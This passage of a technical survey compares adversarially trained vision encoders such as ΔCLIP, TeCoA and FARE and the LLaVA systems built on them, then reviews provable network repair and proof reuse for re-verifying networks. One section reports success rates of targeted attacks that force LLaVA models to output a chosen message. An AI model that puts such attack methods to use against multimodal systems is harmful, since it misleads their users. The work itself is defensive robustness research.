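Wang and colleagues trained their model, ΔCLIP, on images adversarially altered to maximise the contrastive loss. They started with small images and weak attacks to save computation.

| Stage | Picture size | Attack steps | ε | Pictures processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

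The researchers trained only the image encoder adversarially from the start. They had already trained the text encoder on clean data, and they kept it frozen.

They compared ΔCLIP with OpenAI's CLIP and with versions of it fine-tuned with TeCoA or FARE at 4/255. The attack combined two parts of AutoAttack, APGD with cross-entropy loss and APGD with DLR loss, each run for 100 steps. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 4/255. The last row averages nine datasets, including the four listed above it.

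| Test set | CLIP | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% / 0% | 74.9% / 42.5% | 70.8% / 35.4% | 74.8% / 60.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5% / 0% | 19.8% / 3.0% | 23.7% / 2.6% | 46.1% / 21.6% |
| ObjectNet | 71.7% / 0% | 39.6% / 13.1% | 43.9% / 9.7% | 63.3% / 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% / 0% | 78.4% / 29.7% | 76.3% / 27.2% | 95.1% / 68.0% |
| Cars | 79.4% / 0% | 37.8% / 8.5% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 91.7% / 88.0% |
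| Aircraft | 33.3% / 0% | 11.8% / 2.0% | 22.0% / 2.4% | 40.3% / 30.4% |
| EuroSAT | 61.4% / 0% | 22.5% / 6.5% | 18.2% / 11.1% | 37.8% / 5.0% |
| Average of nine | 72.7% / 0% | 47.8% / 23.3% | 56.6% / 23.8% | 73.0% / 56.3% |

Each robust accuracy figure comes from 1,000 random pictures, so it could be off by about three points. That is far too little to explain the 17.5-point gap between ΔCLIP and TeCoA on ImageNet. TeCoA also had an advantage on that dataset because it was trained on ImageNet's pictures and labels.

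The gap is wider on most of the other datasets. On cars, ΔCLIP is more accurate under attack than the original CLIP is on clean pictures. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on ImageNet makes a model overfit to it. That would explain why TeCoA keeps its clean accuracy on ImageNet but loses an average of 25 points on the nine other datasets.

Wang and colleagues say that ΔCLIP is robust with little or no loss in clean performance. This is true on average but not on every dataset. ΔCLIP's clean accuracy is 31 points below CLIP's on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard models tend to get wrong, and 24 points below on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. On EuroSAT, ΔCLIP is also the least robust of the three hardened models.

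### LLaVA with each encoder

Wang and colleagues built LLaVA systems on each encoder and attacked them on 500 examples per task. They scored COCO captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones, and VQAv2 answers by accuracy. ΔLLaVA combines the ΔCLIP encoder with LLaVA's ordinary instruction tuning, the stage that teaches the system to follow requests about pictures. For Δ²LLaVA, they also attacked the pictures during that stage to make the language model predict the wrong next word. The table includes the version tuned at 8/255.

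| System | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 94.0 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| Δ²LLaVA | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

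Most of the improvement comes from the encoder. Attacking the images during instruction tuning helps mainly against perturbations of 8/255, where it adds 11 points on VQAv2, but it lowers clean accuracy by five points.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave the ordinary system a 336-pixel CLIP encoder, and it scored 76.6% on clean VQAv2 questions, compared with 75.9% for ΔLLaVA. ΔLLaVA scores higher than the ordinary system in this table, but it takes pictures of 336 × 336 pixels, while the ordinary encoder here takes 224 × 224.

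When an attacker tries to make the model output one exact message, all the robust encoders resist attacks at 4/255. At 16/255, the attacker succeeded in 27% of 60 attempts against TeCoA, 65% against FARE and 55% against ΔLLaVA, so adversarial pretraining alone was no better than TeCoA. Δ²LLaVA cut the rate to 3%. TeCoA's low rate is partly misleading, because the LLaVA model using it tends to describe pictures badly. Under attacks at 4/255 that failed to produce the message, its captions scored 65 on CIDEr, compared with 121 for ΔLLaVA.

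Wang and colleagues also tried adversarial instruction tuning on a LLaVA model with the ordinary CLIP encoder. They report a "completely crashed model" but give no figures. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tried much the same thing in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, and both clean and robust performance fell. When they started from a robust encoder instead, adversarial training improved their system's question-answering accuracy under attack by 4.3%.

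The likely reason is that instruction tuning mainly trains the parts after the encoder. LLaVA's standard recipe freezes the encoder, and Wang and colleagues trained it at only a twentieth of the base learning rate. The language model then has to learn from features that the attack has distorted. TeCoA and FARE show that an ordinary CLIP encoder can gain some robustness when training focuses on it. Wang and colleagues do not mention trying a gradual increase in ε, which worked for several ordinary image models that failed at a fixed ε.

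### Differences other than timing

ΔCLIP differs from the fine-tuned models in much more than when the attacks began.

| | TeCoA and FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14, about twice as large |
| Picture size | 224 × 224 | 336 × 336 |
| Web data | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | DataComp-1B, over a billion pairs |
| Captions | From the web | Half from the web, half machine-written |
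| Additional training task | None | Writing captions |
| Attacked pictures | ImageNet, about 1.3 million | 5.76 billion, with repeats |
| Largest ε in training | 4/255 | 8/255 |

A fair test of timing would require an ordinary ViT-H/14 trained on the same pictures and captions, then fine-tuned on a similar number of attacked pictures. Wang and colleagues did not train such a model, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the gap comes from starting adversarial training early.

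Some of these differences clearly matter. OpenCLIP, a public reproduction of CLIP, has an encoder the same size as OpenAI's but was trained on different web data. It classifies 89.6% of the clean car pictures correctly, compared with 77.9% for OpenAI's model at the same picture size. ΔCLIP's lead on cars may therefore be due in good part to its data.

Adversarial training from the start is also not enough by itself. Malik, Naseer and Khan took several encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained, learned a linear map from each encoder's features to CLIP's, and tested zero-shot classification under attack at 1/255. Encoders trained from scratch on ImageNet alone did poorly, while those trained on captioned web images did well. The web-trained encoders were also larger, but the ImageNet group included a large convolutional network, ConvNeXt-L, so size is unlikely to be the whole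 explanation.

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, put two of these web-trained encoders into LLaVA. Under attack at 4/255, the captions on COCO scored 73.6 with the ViT-H encoder and only three points more, 76.6, with the larger ViT-G, compared with 35.1 for FARE. On clean pictures, FARE scored 117.3 and the two web-trained encoders 108.4 and 110.4, so adversarial pretraining at web scale does not always preserve clean performance better than fine-tuning.

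The researchers in that study also trained LLaVA's language components to work with the web-trained encoders, whereas they treat FARE as a plug-in for a LLaVA trained on ordinary CLIP features. Some of the improvement may come from this extra adaptation.

### Training costs

Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a TPU v4-512, a cluster of 256 Google AI chips, or roughly 43,000 chip-hours. Wang and colleagues then tuned the 8/255 version of Δ²LLaVA for about a day and a half on 32 GPUs, or roughly 1,150 GPU-hours.

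Fine-tuning takes far less computation than adversarial training from the start. FARE runs for only two epochs on ImageNet, or about 2.6 million attacked pictures. By a rough count of gradient computations, adjusted for picture and encoder size, ΔCLIP takes about 500 times as much computation as FARE on a ViT-L/14 with ten attack steps per update. A single GPU is enough to fine-tune a much smaller encoder, ViT-B/32. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that TeCoA took 801 seconds per epoch on one A100 with Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. At that rate, the paper's ten epochs would take a little over two hours.

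Anyone who downloads a finished ΔCLIP encoder can skip pretraining. But its features differ from CLIP's, so an existing LLaVA has to be trained to use them. The FARE encoder doesn't require this extra training.

Applying strong random transformations to each picture before an ordinary LLaVA processes it takes even less compute. Malik, Naseer and Khan found that this raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models. Their attacker knew the model's weights but didn't know that the user would transform the picture, so an attacker who prepared for the transformations might still succeed.

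### Richer text and training that resembles CLIP's own

Several newer fine-tuning methods try to reduce the overfitting to ImageNet. Waseda and colleagues' method, QT-AFT, uses a vision-language model to write a description of about 50 words for each ImageNet picture. The loss adds a contrastive term to FARE's:

$$L_{\mathrm{QT\text{-}AFT}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\big\|f_\theta(x'_i) - f_{\mathrm{orig}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2 - \lambda\log\frac{e^{\cos(f_\theta(x'_i),\,g(t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(f_\theta(x'_i),\,g(t_j))/\tau}}\right],$$

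where t_i is the description of picture i and λ is 10. The attacker now has to move the picture away from both its original features and its description.

With a ViT-B/16 encoder, QT-AFT averaged 25.8% robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 4/255 on 16 datasets other than ImageNet, compared with 22.4% for FARE and 21.8% for TeCoA. Replacing the descriptions with class names lowered QT-AFT's average to 23.3%, and removing adjectives and adverbs from the descriptions lowered it to 24.3%. On a dataset of textures, whose class names are mostly adjectives, removing the nouns raised robust accuracy from 14.6% to 20.8%, so which words are useful evidently depends on the task.

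Zhang, Huang and colleagues' method, SAFT, also enriches the text, but it writes descriptions for each class instead of each picture. It works as follows:

1. Ask a language model what each class looks like.
2. Use CLIP's text encoder to measure how similar each description is to the class name, and keep the five most similar. This removes many of the language model's mistakes.
3. Alter each training picture to lower its average similarity to the five descriptions.
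4. Train the image encoder to raise that average again.

The idea for SAFT came from a test on six animal classes. Attacks that always reduced a picture's similarity to the caption "a photo of a [class]" reduced its similarity to richer descriptions only 64.8% of the time. SAFT took 37% longer per epoch than TeCoA and used nearly three times as much memory.

SAFT improves only slightly on TGA-ZSR, the method whose loss it builds on, under AutoAttack, the strongest test. With ViT-B/32 at 1/255, SAFT averaged 35.4% on 15 datasets under 100-step PGD, compared with 31.5% for TGA-ZSR. Under AutoAttack, SAFT scored 30.1% and TGA-ZSR 28.9%. TGA-ZSR's own robustness is also doubtful, because when Xing and colleagues trained it on ImageNet, it scored 37.9% under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack, a pattern typical of gradient masking. Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained theirs on Tiny-ImageNet, which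 may explain part of the difference between the two AutoAttack results for TGA-ZSR. Their results for the larger ViT-L/14 look wrong, since SAFT's robust and clean accuracy match to two decimal places on three datasets.

Xing and colleagues changed the training data as well as the text. Their method, AdvFLYP, continues CLIP's own training on one million pictures and captions from the web, with attacks on the pictures. It uses the contrastive loss, so the attacker alters all the pictures in a batch together. The full version also penalizes changes in an attacked picture's features, or in its similarities to the captions, relative to what the original CLIP computes for the same attacked picture and what the new encoder computes for the clean one.

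The table shows Xing and colleagues' averages over 14 datasets for ViT-B/32 at 1/255. PMG-AFT is an earlier method that extends TeCoA with a penalty on changes in similarity.

| Method | Training data | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | ImageNet | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | ImageNet, class names | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | ImageNet, class names | 54.3% | 33.9% |
| AdvFLYP, no penalties | Web pictures and captions | 54.3% | 34.9% |
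| AdvFLYP, full | Web pictures and captions | 55.8% | 37.7% |

Xing and colleagues credit both the web data and the contrastive loss, but their other tests suggest that richer text matters more than either. Training on ImageNet with class names and the contrastive loss gave 31.2% robust accuracy, slightly worse than TeCoA. With machine-written descriptions and the full loss, it reached 36.9%. Switching from ImageNet to web images added less than a percentage point.

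*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports an average robustness gain of 6.4% over FARE, also at 1/255. That attack is too weak to compare the gain with ΔCLIP's results. For example, AdvFLYP's encoder, which was trained at 1/255, kept only about 4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

### How much of the gap the newer methods close

QT-AFT is the closest comparison, because Waseda and colleagues also trained a ViT-L/14 and tested it at 4/255. They attacked 1,000 images per dataset with all four parts of AutoAttack, whereas Wang and colleagues used only two of them. The table covers ImageNet and the eight other datasets used in both studies. The ΔCLIP figures are from Wang and colleagues, and the rest are from Waseda and colleagues.

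| Model | ImageNet, robust | Eight datasets, clean | Eight datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 42.0% | 41.4% | 19.3% |
| FARE | 33.2% | 50.2% | 19.8% |
| QT-AFT | 32.3% | 52.4% | 20.4% |
| ΔCLIP | 60.0% | 71.5% | 53.3% |

The difference between the attacks probably matters little here, since the two studies' robust accuracies for TeCoA and FARE on ImageNet agree to within about two points. Their clean accuracies differ by more, perhaps because the studies used differently worded class captions.

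QT-AFT closes about 2% of the gap in robust accuracy between FARE and ΔCLIP on the eight datasets, and none of the gap on ImageNet. It does improve clean accuracy, by two points on the eight datasets.

More data might close more of the gap. When the full version of AdvFLYP was trained on one million image-text pairs from the web instead of 100,000, its accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 rose from 31.8% to 37.7%, and its clean accuracy rose from 53.7% to 55.8%. Xing and colleagues stopped at one million pairs to limit training time, while ΔCLIP processed several thousand times as many images.

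## Repairing a network by editing its weights

Adversarial fine-tuning makes a network more robust on average, but sometimes a developer knows exactly which mistakes to fix. For example, a classifier may mislabel photographs in a known list, or a collision-avoidance network may output an instruction to turn towards another aircraft. Repair means finding a small change to a trained network that makes it meet a stated specification without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

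The specification for a repair can cover a finite set of points, such as 100 photographs and their correct labels. A developer can check such a repair by running the network on every photograph. A specification can also cover a region, such as every situation in which another aircraft is closer than a certain distance. A region contains infinitely many inputs, so the developer needs a proof that the repaired network meets the specification on all of them.

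Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, gave a method for each case. Each method finds the smallest change to one layer that makes the network meet the specification, or proves that no such change exists. The guarantee applies to a modified type of network, which they call a decoupled network.

### The decoupled network

A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. For any input to the network, some units are on and the rest are off. Across inputs that share the same activation pattern, the network is a linear function of its input. A ReLU network therefore divides the input space into pieces, called linear regions, and computes a different linear function on each.

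A weight affects both the linear function within a region and the position of the region's edges. Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a network that has one input, x. For positive inputs, it computes

$$y = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1).$$

The second unit switches on at x = 1. Changing its weight from 1 to 2 makes it compute ReLU(2x − 1), which doubles its slope and makes it switch on at x = 0.5 instead. As a weight changes, units can switch on or off for the inputs that need repair, so the output is not a linear function of the weight. With many units, finding the best change to even one layer is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

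A decoupled network avoids this by keeping two copies of the weights:

1. The activation copy keeps the original weights. It processes the input and records which units are on.
2. The value copy processes the same input, but each of its units is on only if the matching unit in the activation copy is on. A unit that is on passes its input through, even if that input is negative.
3. The output of the value copy is the output of the network.

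While the two copies are identical, the decoupled network computes the same function as the original. The developer then edits one layer of the value copy. The activation pattern for each input stays fixed, so the output changes linearly with the edited weights:

$$N'(x) = N(x) + J_x\,\Delta,$$

where Δ is the list of weight changes and J_x contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to those weights. In an ordinary network, this formula is only an approximation for small changes. Here it is exact for changes of any size, provided that they are all in one layer.

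Many specifications consist of linear inequalities on the output. For instance, "the answer is squirrel" means the squirrel score is higher than every other score. Substituting the formula above turns these inequalities into linear inequalities on Δ. Finding the smallest Δ that satisfies them, measured by the sum of the changes or by the largest one, is a linear program. Standard software can solve it in polynomial time.

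### A repair worked by hand

The small network above outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. Suppose that the specification requires an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. Let a be the change in the first unit's weight, b the change in the second unit's weight, and c the change in the second unit's constant term. At x = 0.5 only the first unit is on, and at x = 1.5 both are on, so

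$$N'(0.5) = -0.5 - 0.5a, \qquad N'(1.5) = -1 - 1.5a + 1.5b + c.$$

To meet the requirement at 0.5, a must be between 0.6 and 1. A larger a also pushes the output at 1.5 further down, so the smallest repair uses a = 0.6. The output at 1.5 is then −1.9 + 1.5b + c, which must be at least −0.2, so 1.5b + c ≥ 1.7. Changing b has more effect than changing c by the same amount, so the smallest repair sets b to 1.7/1.5, or about 1.13, and leaves c at zero. The outputs are now −0.8 and −0.2, as required.

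The new weights would not work in an ordinary network. The second unit would compute ReLU(2.13x − 1), which is already on at x = 0.5, and the output there would be −0.73. The decoupled network keeps the unit off until x = 1.

The repair also changes the output at inputs that the specification doesn't cover. At x = 2, the output goes from −1 to 0.07. The original function is continuous, but the repaired one jumps from −1.6 just below x = 1 to −0.47 just above it. The repair is the smallest change to the layer's weights that satisfies the specification, but this doesn't limit how much the output changes at other inputs.

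For a region repair, suppose instead that the output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The edge at x = 1 divides this interval into two pieces, and the output is a straight line on each. A straight line stays within two limits if both its ends do, so it is enough to constrain the output at 0.5, at 1.5, and at 1 on both pieces. Changing the first unit's weight by −0.2 gives −0.4 at 0.5, −0.8 at 1 on both pieces, and −0.7 at 1.5. These values are all within the limits, so the repair is proven for the whole interval.

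This works because editing the value copy does not move the edges of the pieces. With more inputs, the pieces are flat-sided shapes, and the developer constrains the output at their corners. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute them only along lines and on two-dimensional slices. Region repair also requires activation functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, while point repair works with smooth ones too.

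### Three tests of provable repair

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with fine-tuning all the weights on the same points, or on sampled points when the specification covered a region. In the table, "similar inputs" have the same kind of fault but were not used in the repair.

| Task | Method | Specification | Accuracy lost elsewhere | Gain on similar inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
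| 752 photographs | Provable repair, best layer | Met | 5.3 points | Not tested | 8 minutes |
| | Fine-tuning, two settings | Met | 13.4 and 15.4 points | Not tested | 153 and 82 minutes |
| 100 lines of foggy digits | Provable repair, layer 2 | Proved | 2.4 points | 42.9 points | 11 minutes |
| | Provable repair, layer 3 | Proved | 5.9 points | 46.0 points | 18 seconds |
| | Fine-tuning, better setting | Not proved | 3.2 points | 60.0 points | 1.6 seconds |
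| | Fine-tuning, worse setting | Not proved | 31.4 points | 37.7 points | 3.1 seconds |
| Ten slices, collision avoidance | Provable repair | Proved | 0 points | 94.7 points | 21 seconds |
| | Fine-tuning | Not met | 11.9 points | 96.0 points | Stopped at 78 minutes |

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested provable repair on SqueezeNet, a network with 727,626 parameters, using photographs from a collection that image classifiers often get wrong. Cut down to nine classes, the network scored 93.6% on ordinary photographs and 18.6% on the difficult ones. After provable repair, it classified all 752 difficult photographs correctly and lost less accuracy on ordinary photographs than it did after fine-tuning. Repairing the best layer took eight minutes, but trying all ten candidate layers in turn took over four hours. Sotoudeh and Thakur picked the best layer using the same 500 or so photographs on which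 they report the loss of accuracy. The method found a repair in seven layers, proved that none existed in two, and ran out of time on one.

In the second task, each line runs from a clean handwritten digit to a foggy version, so a repair covers every amount of fog in between. The original network scored 96.5% on clean digits and 19.5% on foggy ones. With the better setting, fine-tuning gained 14 points more on new foggy digits than the best provable repair, lost about as much accuracy on clean ones, and took less than two seconds. However, fine-tuning guarantees nothing between the sampled points and depends heavily on the learning rate. With the worse setting and 50 lines, it never converged and left the network's accuracy near chance.

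The third task used one of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The network broke a safety property that covers a five-dimensional region. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired it on ten two-dimensional slices of that region by editing the last layer, the only layer that allowed a repair. The repair made none of 5,466 correct test points wrong, and it removed 5,176 of 5,466 violations found on other slices. The proof for the ten slices is valid, but the network still breaks the property at the other 290 points.

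### Patches for single linear regions

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, object that small weight changes can alter a network's output anywhere. Their method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small patch network for each faulty linear region:

1. Find the linear region A that contains the faulty input.
2. Use a linear program to find a linear correction p(x) that makes the output meet the specification everywhere in A, keeping the largest correction as small as possible.
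3. Build a support network g(x) that equals 1 inside A and falls to 0 a short distance outside it.
4. Add the following patch to the network's output:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(p(x) + K g(x) - K\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-p(x) + K g(x) - K\big),$$

where K is at least as large as p(x) ever gets in size. Inside A, g is 1 and the patch reduces to ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p), which is p. Where g is 0, both terms are zero and the original output is unchanged.

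Fu and Li's example is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 whose output must stay between 0 and 2. In one region it computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). The correction p = 0.5 − 0.5x₁ − x₂ changes this to 2.5x₁ − 0.5. In that region x₁ runs from 0.2 to 1, so the output now runs from 0 to 2. The largest correction is 1, the least that can bring the corner down to 2. (The correction printed in the paper, −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, gives −0.3 at the point (0.2, 0.4), which breaks the lower limit.)

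Fu and Li prove that any faulty input can be repaired by patching the linear region that contains it, and that the patch does not change the output in linear regions that don't touch the patched one. If the patch's effect falls steeply enough outside the patched region, neighbouring regions that met the specification still meet it. The repaired function also stays continuous. However, the patch does not correct other mistakes outside the patched region, which can be very small.

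The table gives accuracy after repair in three of their tests.

| Repair | Original | REASSURE | Decoupled repair | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 handwritten digits | 98.0% | 99.0% | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| 87 regions, collision avoidance | 97.9% | 97.8% | 85.6% | Not tested |
| 50 photographs, AlexNet | 83.1% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 66.9% |

Correcting the 100 faulty digits accounts for the whole increase in accuracy on digits from 98% to 99%, because they came from the 10,000 test pictures used to measure accuracy. The increase is therefore not a sign of better generalisation, but it does show that the patches did almost no damage.

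The simplified collision-avoidance network had three inputs. REASSURE repaired it in 2.5 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for decoupled repair. Each patch added 66 parameters on average, so 87 patches added about 5,700 parameters to a network that had about 3,000. Decoupling only doubles the number of parameters, however many regions need repair.

For AlexNet, which has about 60 million parameters, Fu and Li attached the patches to a late layer because the input images have too many dimensions. The patches are then local in the space of that layer's features. Two very different images can have similar features, so we can no longer tell from the guarantee which images keep their old answers.

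### Patches for neighbourhoods of an input

Correcting an adversarial example does not stop an attacker from finding another one nearby. Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, measured this on a convolutional network for handwritten digits. With ε = 0.1, decoupled repair corrected all 1,000 adversarial examples and lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points. The repaired network also correctly classified 90.3% of other adversarial examples from the same neighbourhoods, but AutoAttack still found adversarial examples in all 1,000 neighbourhoods. After training with TRADES, a standard adversarial training method, the network resisted AutoAttack in 70.1% of them and lost half a point of clean accuracy. REASSURE ran out of time or memory above 200 examples, and with 200, its repaired network correctly classified 13% of the other adversarial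 examples.

Chi and colleagues' method, PatchPro, therefore repairs the whole neighbourhood of each picture, meaning every input within ε of it. It trains a separate patch for each neighbourhood. As in certified training, it does this by lowering a verifier's bound, here on how far any wrong class's score can exceed the correct class's score. Once the bound is below zero for every wrong class, the neighbourhood is provably safe. If training stalls, the method splits the neighbourhood into smaller boxes and bounds each one separately. When the network runs, an indicator checks whether the input lies in a repaired neighbourhood and, if so, adds the output of that neighbourhood's patch to the network's output.

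PatchPro repaired every neighbourhood of the digit networks without reducing clean accuracy. The proof is valid but less impressive than it sounds, because the indicator already stores each picture and measures an input's distance to it. A rule that returned the stored picture's label for any input within ε of it would meet the same specification without a patch, as long as neighbourhoods with different labels didn't overlap.

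The results for new pictures are more misleading. For an input outside the repaired neighbourhoods, PatchPro uses the patches for the class the original network predicts. In the tests, it chose these patches from the clean picture and kept them during the attack. Under AutoAttack at both 4/255 and 8/255, two CIFAR-10 networks scored 93.4% and 88.3%, exactly their clean accuracies. A patch that added a large number to its own class's score would do just as well in this test. In practice, the defender sees only the altered picture and cannot choose patches from the clean one. The CIFAR-10 repairs also have no proof, because Chi and colleagues trained the patches on a box of internal features estimated from sampled attacks.

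PatchPro is more useful for a safety property with a fixed input region, because the indicator then works without a clean picture. Chi and colleagues repaired 35 ACAS Xu networks that violated one such property, taking an average of 21 seconds per network. Each patch was as large as the original network. The repairs changed none of the 5,000 test answers for any network, whereas decoupled repair changed 89% on average and REASSURE changed 85%. The REASSURE figure is hard to reconcile with Fu and Li's locality theorem, unless the test inputs lay close to the repaired regions or the support networks' outputs fell too gradually outside those regions.

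### Retraining with reachability analysis

A developer who has the training data can also let every weight change and prove the result afterwards. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, repeat the following steps:

1. Compute exactly which inputs in each property's region lead to unsafe outputs. This means following the region through the network and splitting it wherever a ReLU unit could be either on or off.
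2. Take the corners of the unsafe pieces and pair each with the nearest safe output.
3. Add these pairs to the training data and retrain.
4. Stop when no unsafe inputs remain and accuracy is above a threshold.

Of 45 networks trained for collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLU units and five inputs, 11 violated at least one of three safety properties. All 11 repairs succeeded, changing accuracy by −0.3 to +2.3 points. Nine repairs took less than a minute, and the slowest took 18 minutes.

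The final check covers all five input dimensions, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur's proof covered only slices. But the loop is not guaranteed to finish, and in the worst case the number of pieces doubles with every ReLU unit. Outside the three properties, accuracy on test data is the only evidence of how the repaired network behaves. No repair broke another property on the list, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the properties' regions. Properties with neighbouring or overlapping regions might be harder to repair together.

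### Edits written by a language model

*WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to write programs that edit a network's weights. Each program reads the weights and some examples, then calculates new weights without gradient training. The aim is to add an ability, such as recognising noisy pictures, while keeping the network's existing abilities. The paper measures the edited networks' accuracy but does not prove that the edits work across any region of inputs.

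One program improved a small vision transformer that scored 89.4% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 35.6% under heavy random noise. The transformer divides each picture into patches and computes features for each patch. The program worked as follows:

1. It added noise to clean examples and measured how the patches' features shifted.
2. It found hidden units that did almost nothing on clean pictures.
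3. It rewrote two of these units in each of three layers as a gate. When the features have moved far enough in the direction typical of noise, the gate opens and subtracts the measured shift.

In the layer where the edit had the most effect, the gate opened on 99.5% of noisy patches and 0.5% of clean ones. The program changed 3,846 of the network's 3.7 million weights. Accuracy rose by 32.7 points on noisy pictures and by 0.1 points on clean ones. Removing all three gates returned the network to its original accuracy.

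Li and colleagues kept a program only if it lost no more than 20 of 4,000 clean check pictures. The best of eight fine-tuning methods, under the same rule and with the same 128 labelled examples, had a net gain of 22.8 points, counting both noisy and clean accuracy. Without the rule, fine-tuning gained 31.1 points on noisy pictures but lost two points on clean ones, so most of the program's advantage comes from preserving clean accuracy. The programs also vary in quality, with net gains of 32.8, 12.2 and 30.8 points from three separate sessions on this network and type of noise.

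The method also worked on a larger network, an ImageNet classifier with 11.7 million weights. Two programs for noise gained a net 10.5 and 17.6 points, compared with 8.7 for the best fine-tuning. Two programs for reduced contrast gained 8.8 and 14.3, compared with 3.4.

A repair that preserves accuracy on clean inputs can still lower it on corrupted ones. On the small transformer, a program for reduced contrast lowered accuracy on 12 of 25 corrupted versions of the test set, including every noisy one, while fine-tuning for contrast lowered it on two.

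A later edit can also destroy an earlier one. Li and colleagues installed the noise gates in the small transformer, then ran a contrast program written for the original network. The program searched for units that were idle on clean pictures and overwrote two that now formed a noise gate. It caused errors on 1,224 of 4,000 noisy check pictures, and overwriting the two units accounted for 81% of the loss.

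The language model then wrote six new contrast programs for the edited network. They added between 5.2 and 14.5 points of accuracy on low-contrast pictures, and accuracy on noisy pictures changed by less than a quarter of a point. None of them changed the gate that the old program had overwritten. In every session, the language model could read the noise program's code, and each check also reported accuracy on noisy pictures, so the experiment doesn't show which of these kept the new programs from overwriting the gate.

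## Re-verifying a compressed network with the old proof

A network compressed by quantising or pruning usually gives the same answers as the original on nearly every test input, but a proof about the original does not cover the compressed copy. Verifying the copy from scratch can take as long as verifying the original did, so several groups have tried to reuse the old proof to verify the copy faster.

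### Why a weight change voids a proof

The property to be proved usually has the form CᵀY ≥ 0, where Y is the list of outputs and C is a list of fixed coefficients. For example, C = (1, −1) means that the first output must be at least as large as the second. The verifier calculates a lower bound on CᵀY over the input region, using the network's weights at every step. As with the two-input classifier earlier, the old bound may still hold after the weights change, but showing this requires a new calculation.

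An edit to ordinary software often affects only a small part of the program, so a verifier can keep its proof for the rest. Ugare and colleagues point out that an update to a network typically changes weights in many layers, so the verifier can't skip any part of the network. However, the old and new networks behave alike on most inputs, so the same cases are likely to be difficult to verify. The verifier can therefore reuse its record of how it divided up the problem, though it has to calculate the bounds again.

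### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of this research, like several of the repair studies, uses the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, which are a standard test for verifiers. Each network has five inputs, which describe the relative position, direction and speed of two aircraft, and six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

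When a network has only five inputs, a verifier can divide a hard problem by cutting the range of one input in half. This works poorly for image classifiers, which have thousands of inputs, so their verifiers usually split on ReLU units instead.

### IVAN's specification tree

IVAN, the tool built by Ugare and colleagues, works with any branch-and-bound verifier. Such a verifier approximates unstable units, which are on for some inputs in the region and off for others. If the resulting bound is too loose to settle the question, the verifier checks the "on" and "off" cases of one unstable unit separately, and keeps splitting this way until it has proved every case or found a real violation.

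IVAN saves these decisions as a binary tree called a specification tree. The root is the original problem, each split adds two branches, and the leaves are the cases the verifier could settle. Each branch label contains only a unit and its state, so the tree fits any network with the same architecture, whatever its weights.

Ugare and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and four ReLU units. The property requires the output plus 14 to be at least zero. The first lower bound is −7, which proves nothing. After four splits, the verifier has proved the property with a tree of nine nodes, five of them leaves, at a cost of nine bound computations. For a version of the network with slightly different weights, starting from scratch produces the same tree and again takes nine computations. IVAN reduces this number in three ways:

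1. **Reuse.** The verifier skips the nodes that it had to split last time and starts at the five leaves. All five bounds succeed on the updated network, so it needs five computations and no new splits.
2. **Reordering.** The verifier starts from scratch but tries the splits that helped most last time first. In the example, this takes five computations and two splits.
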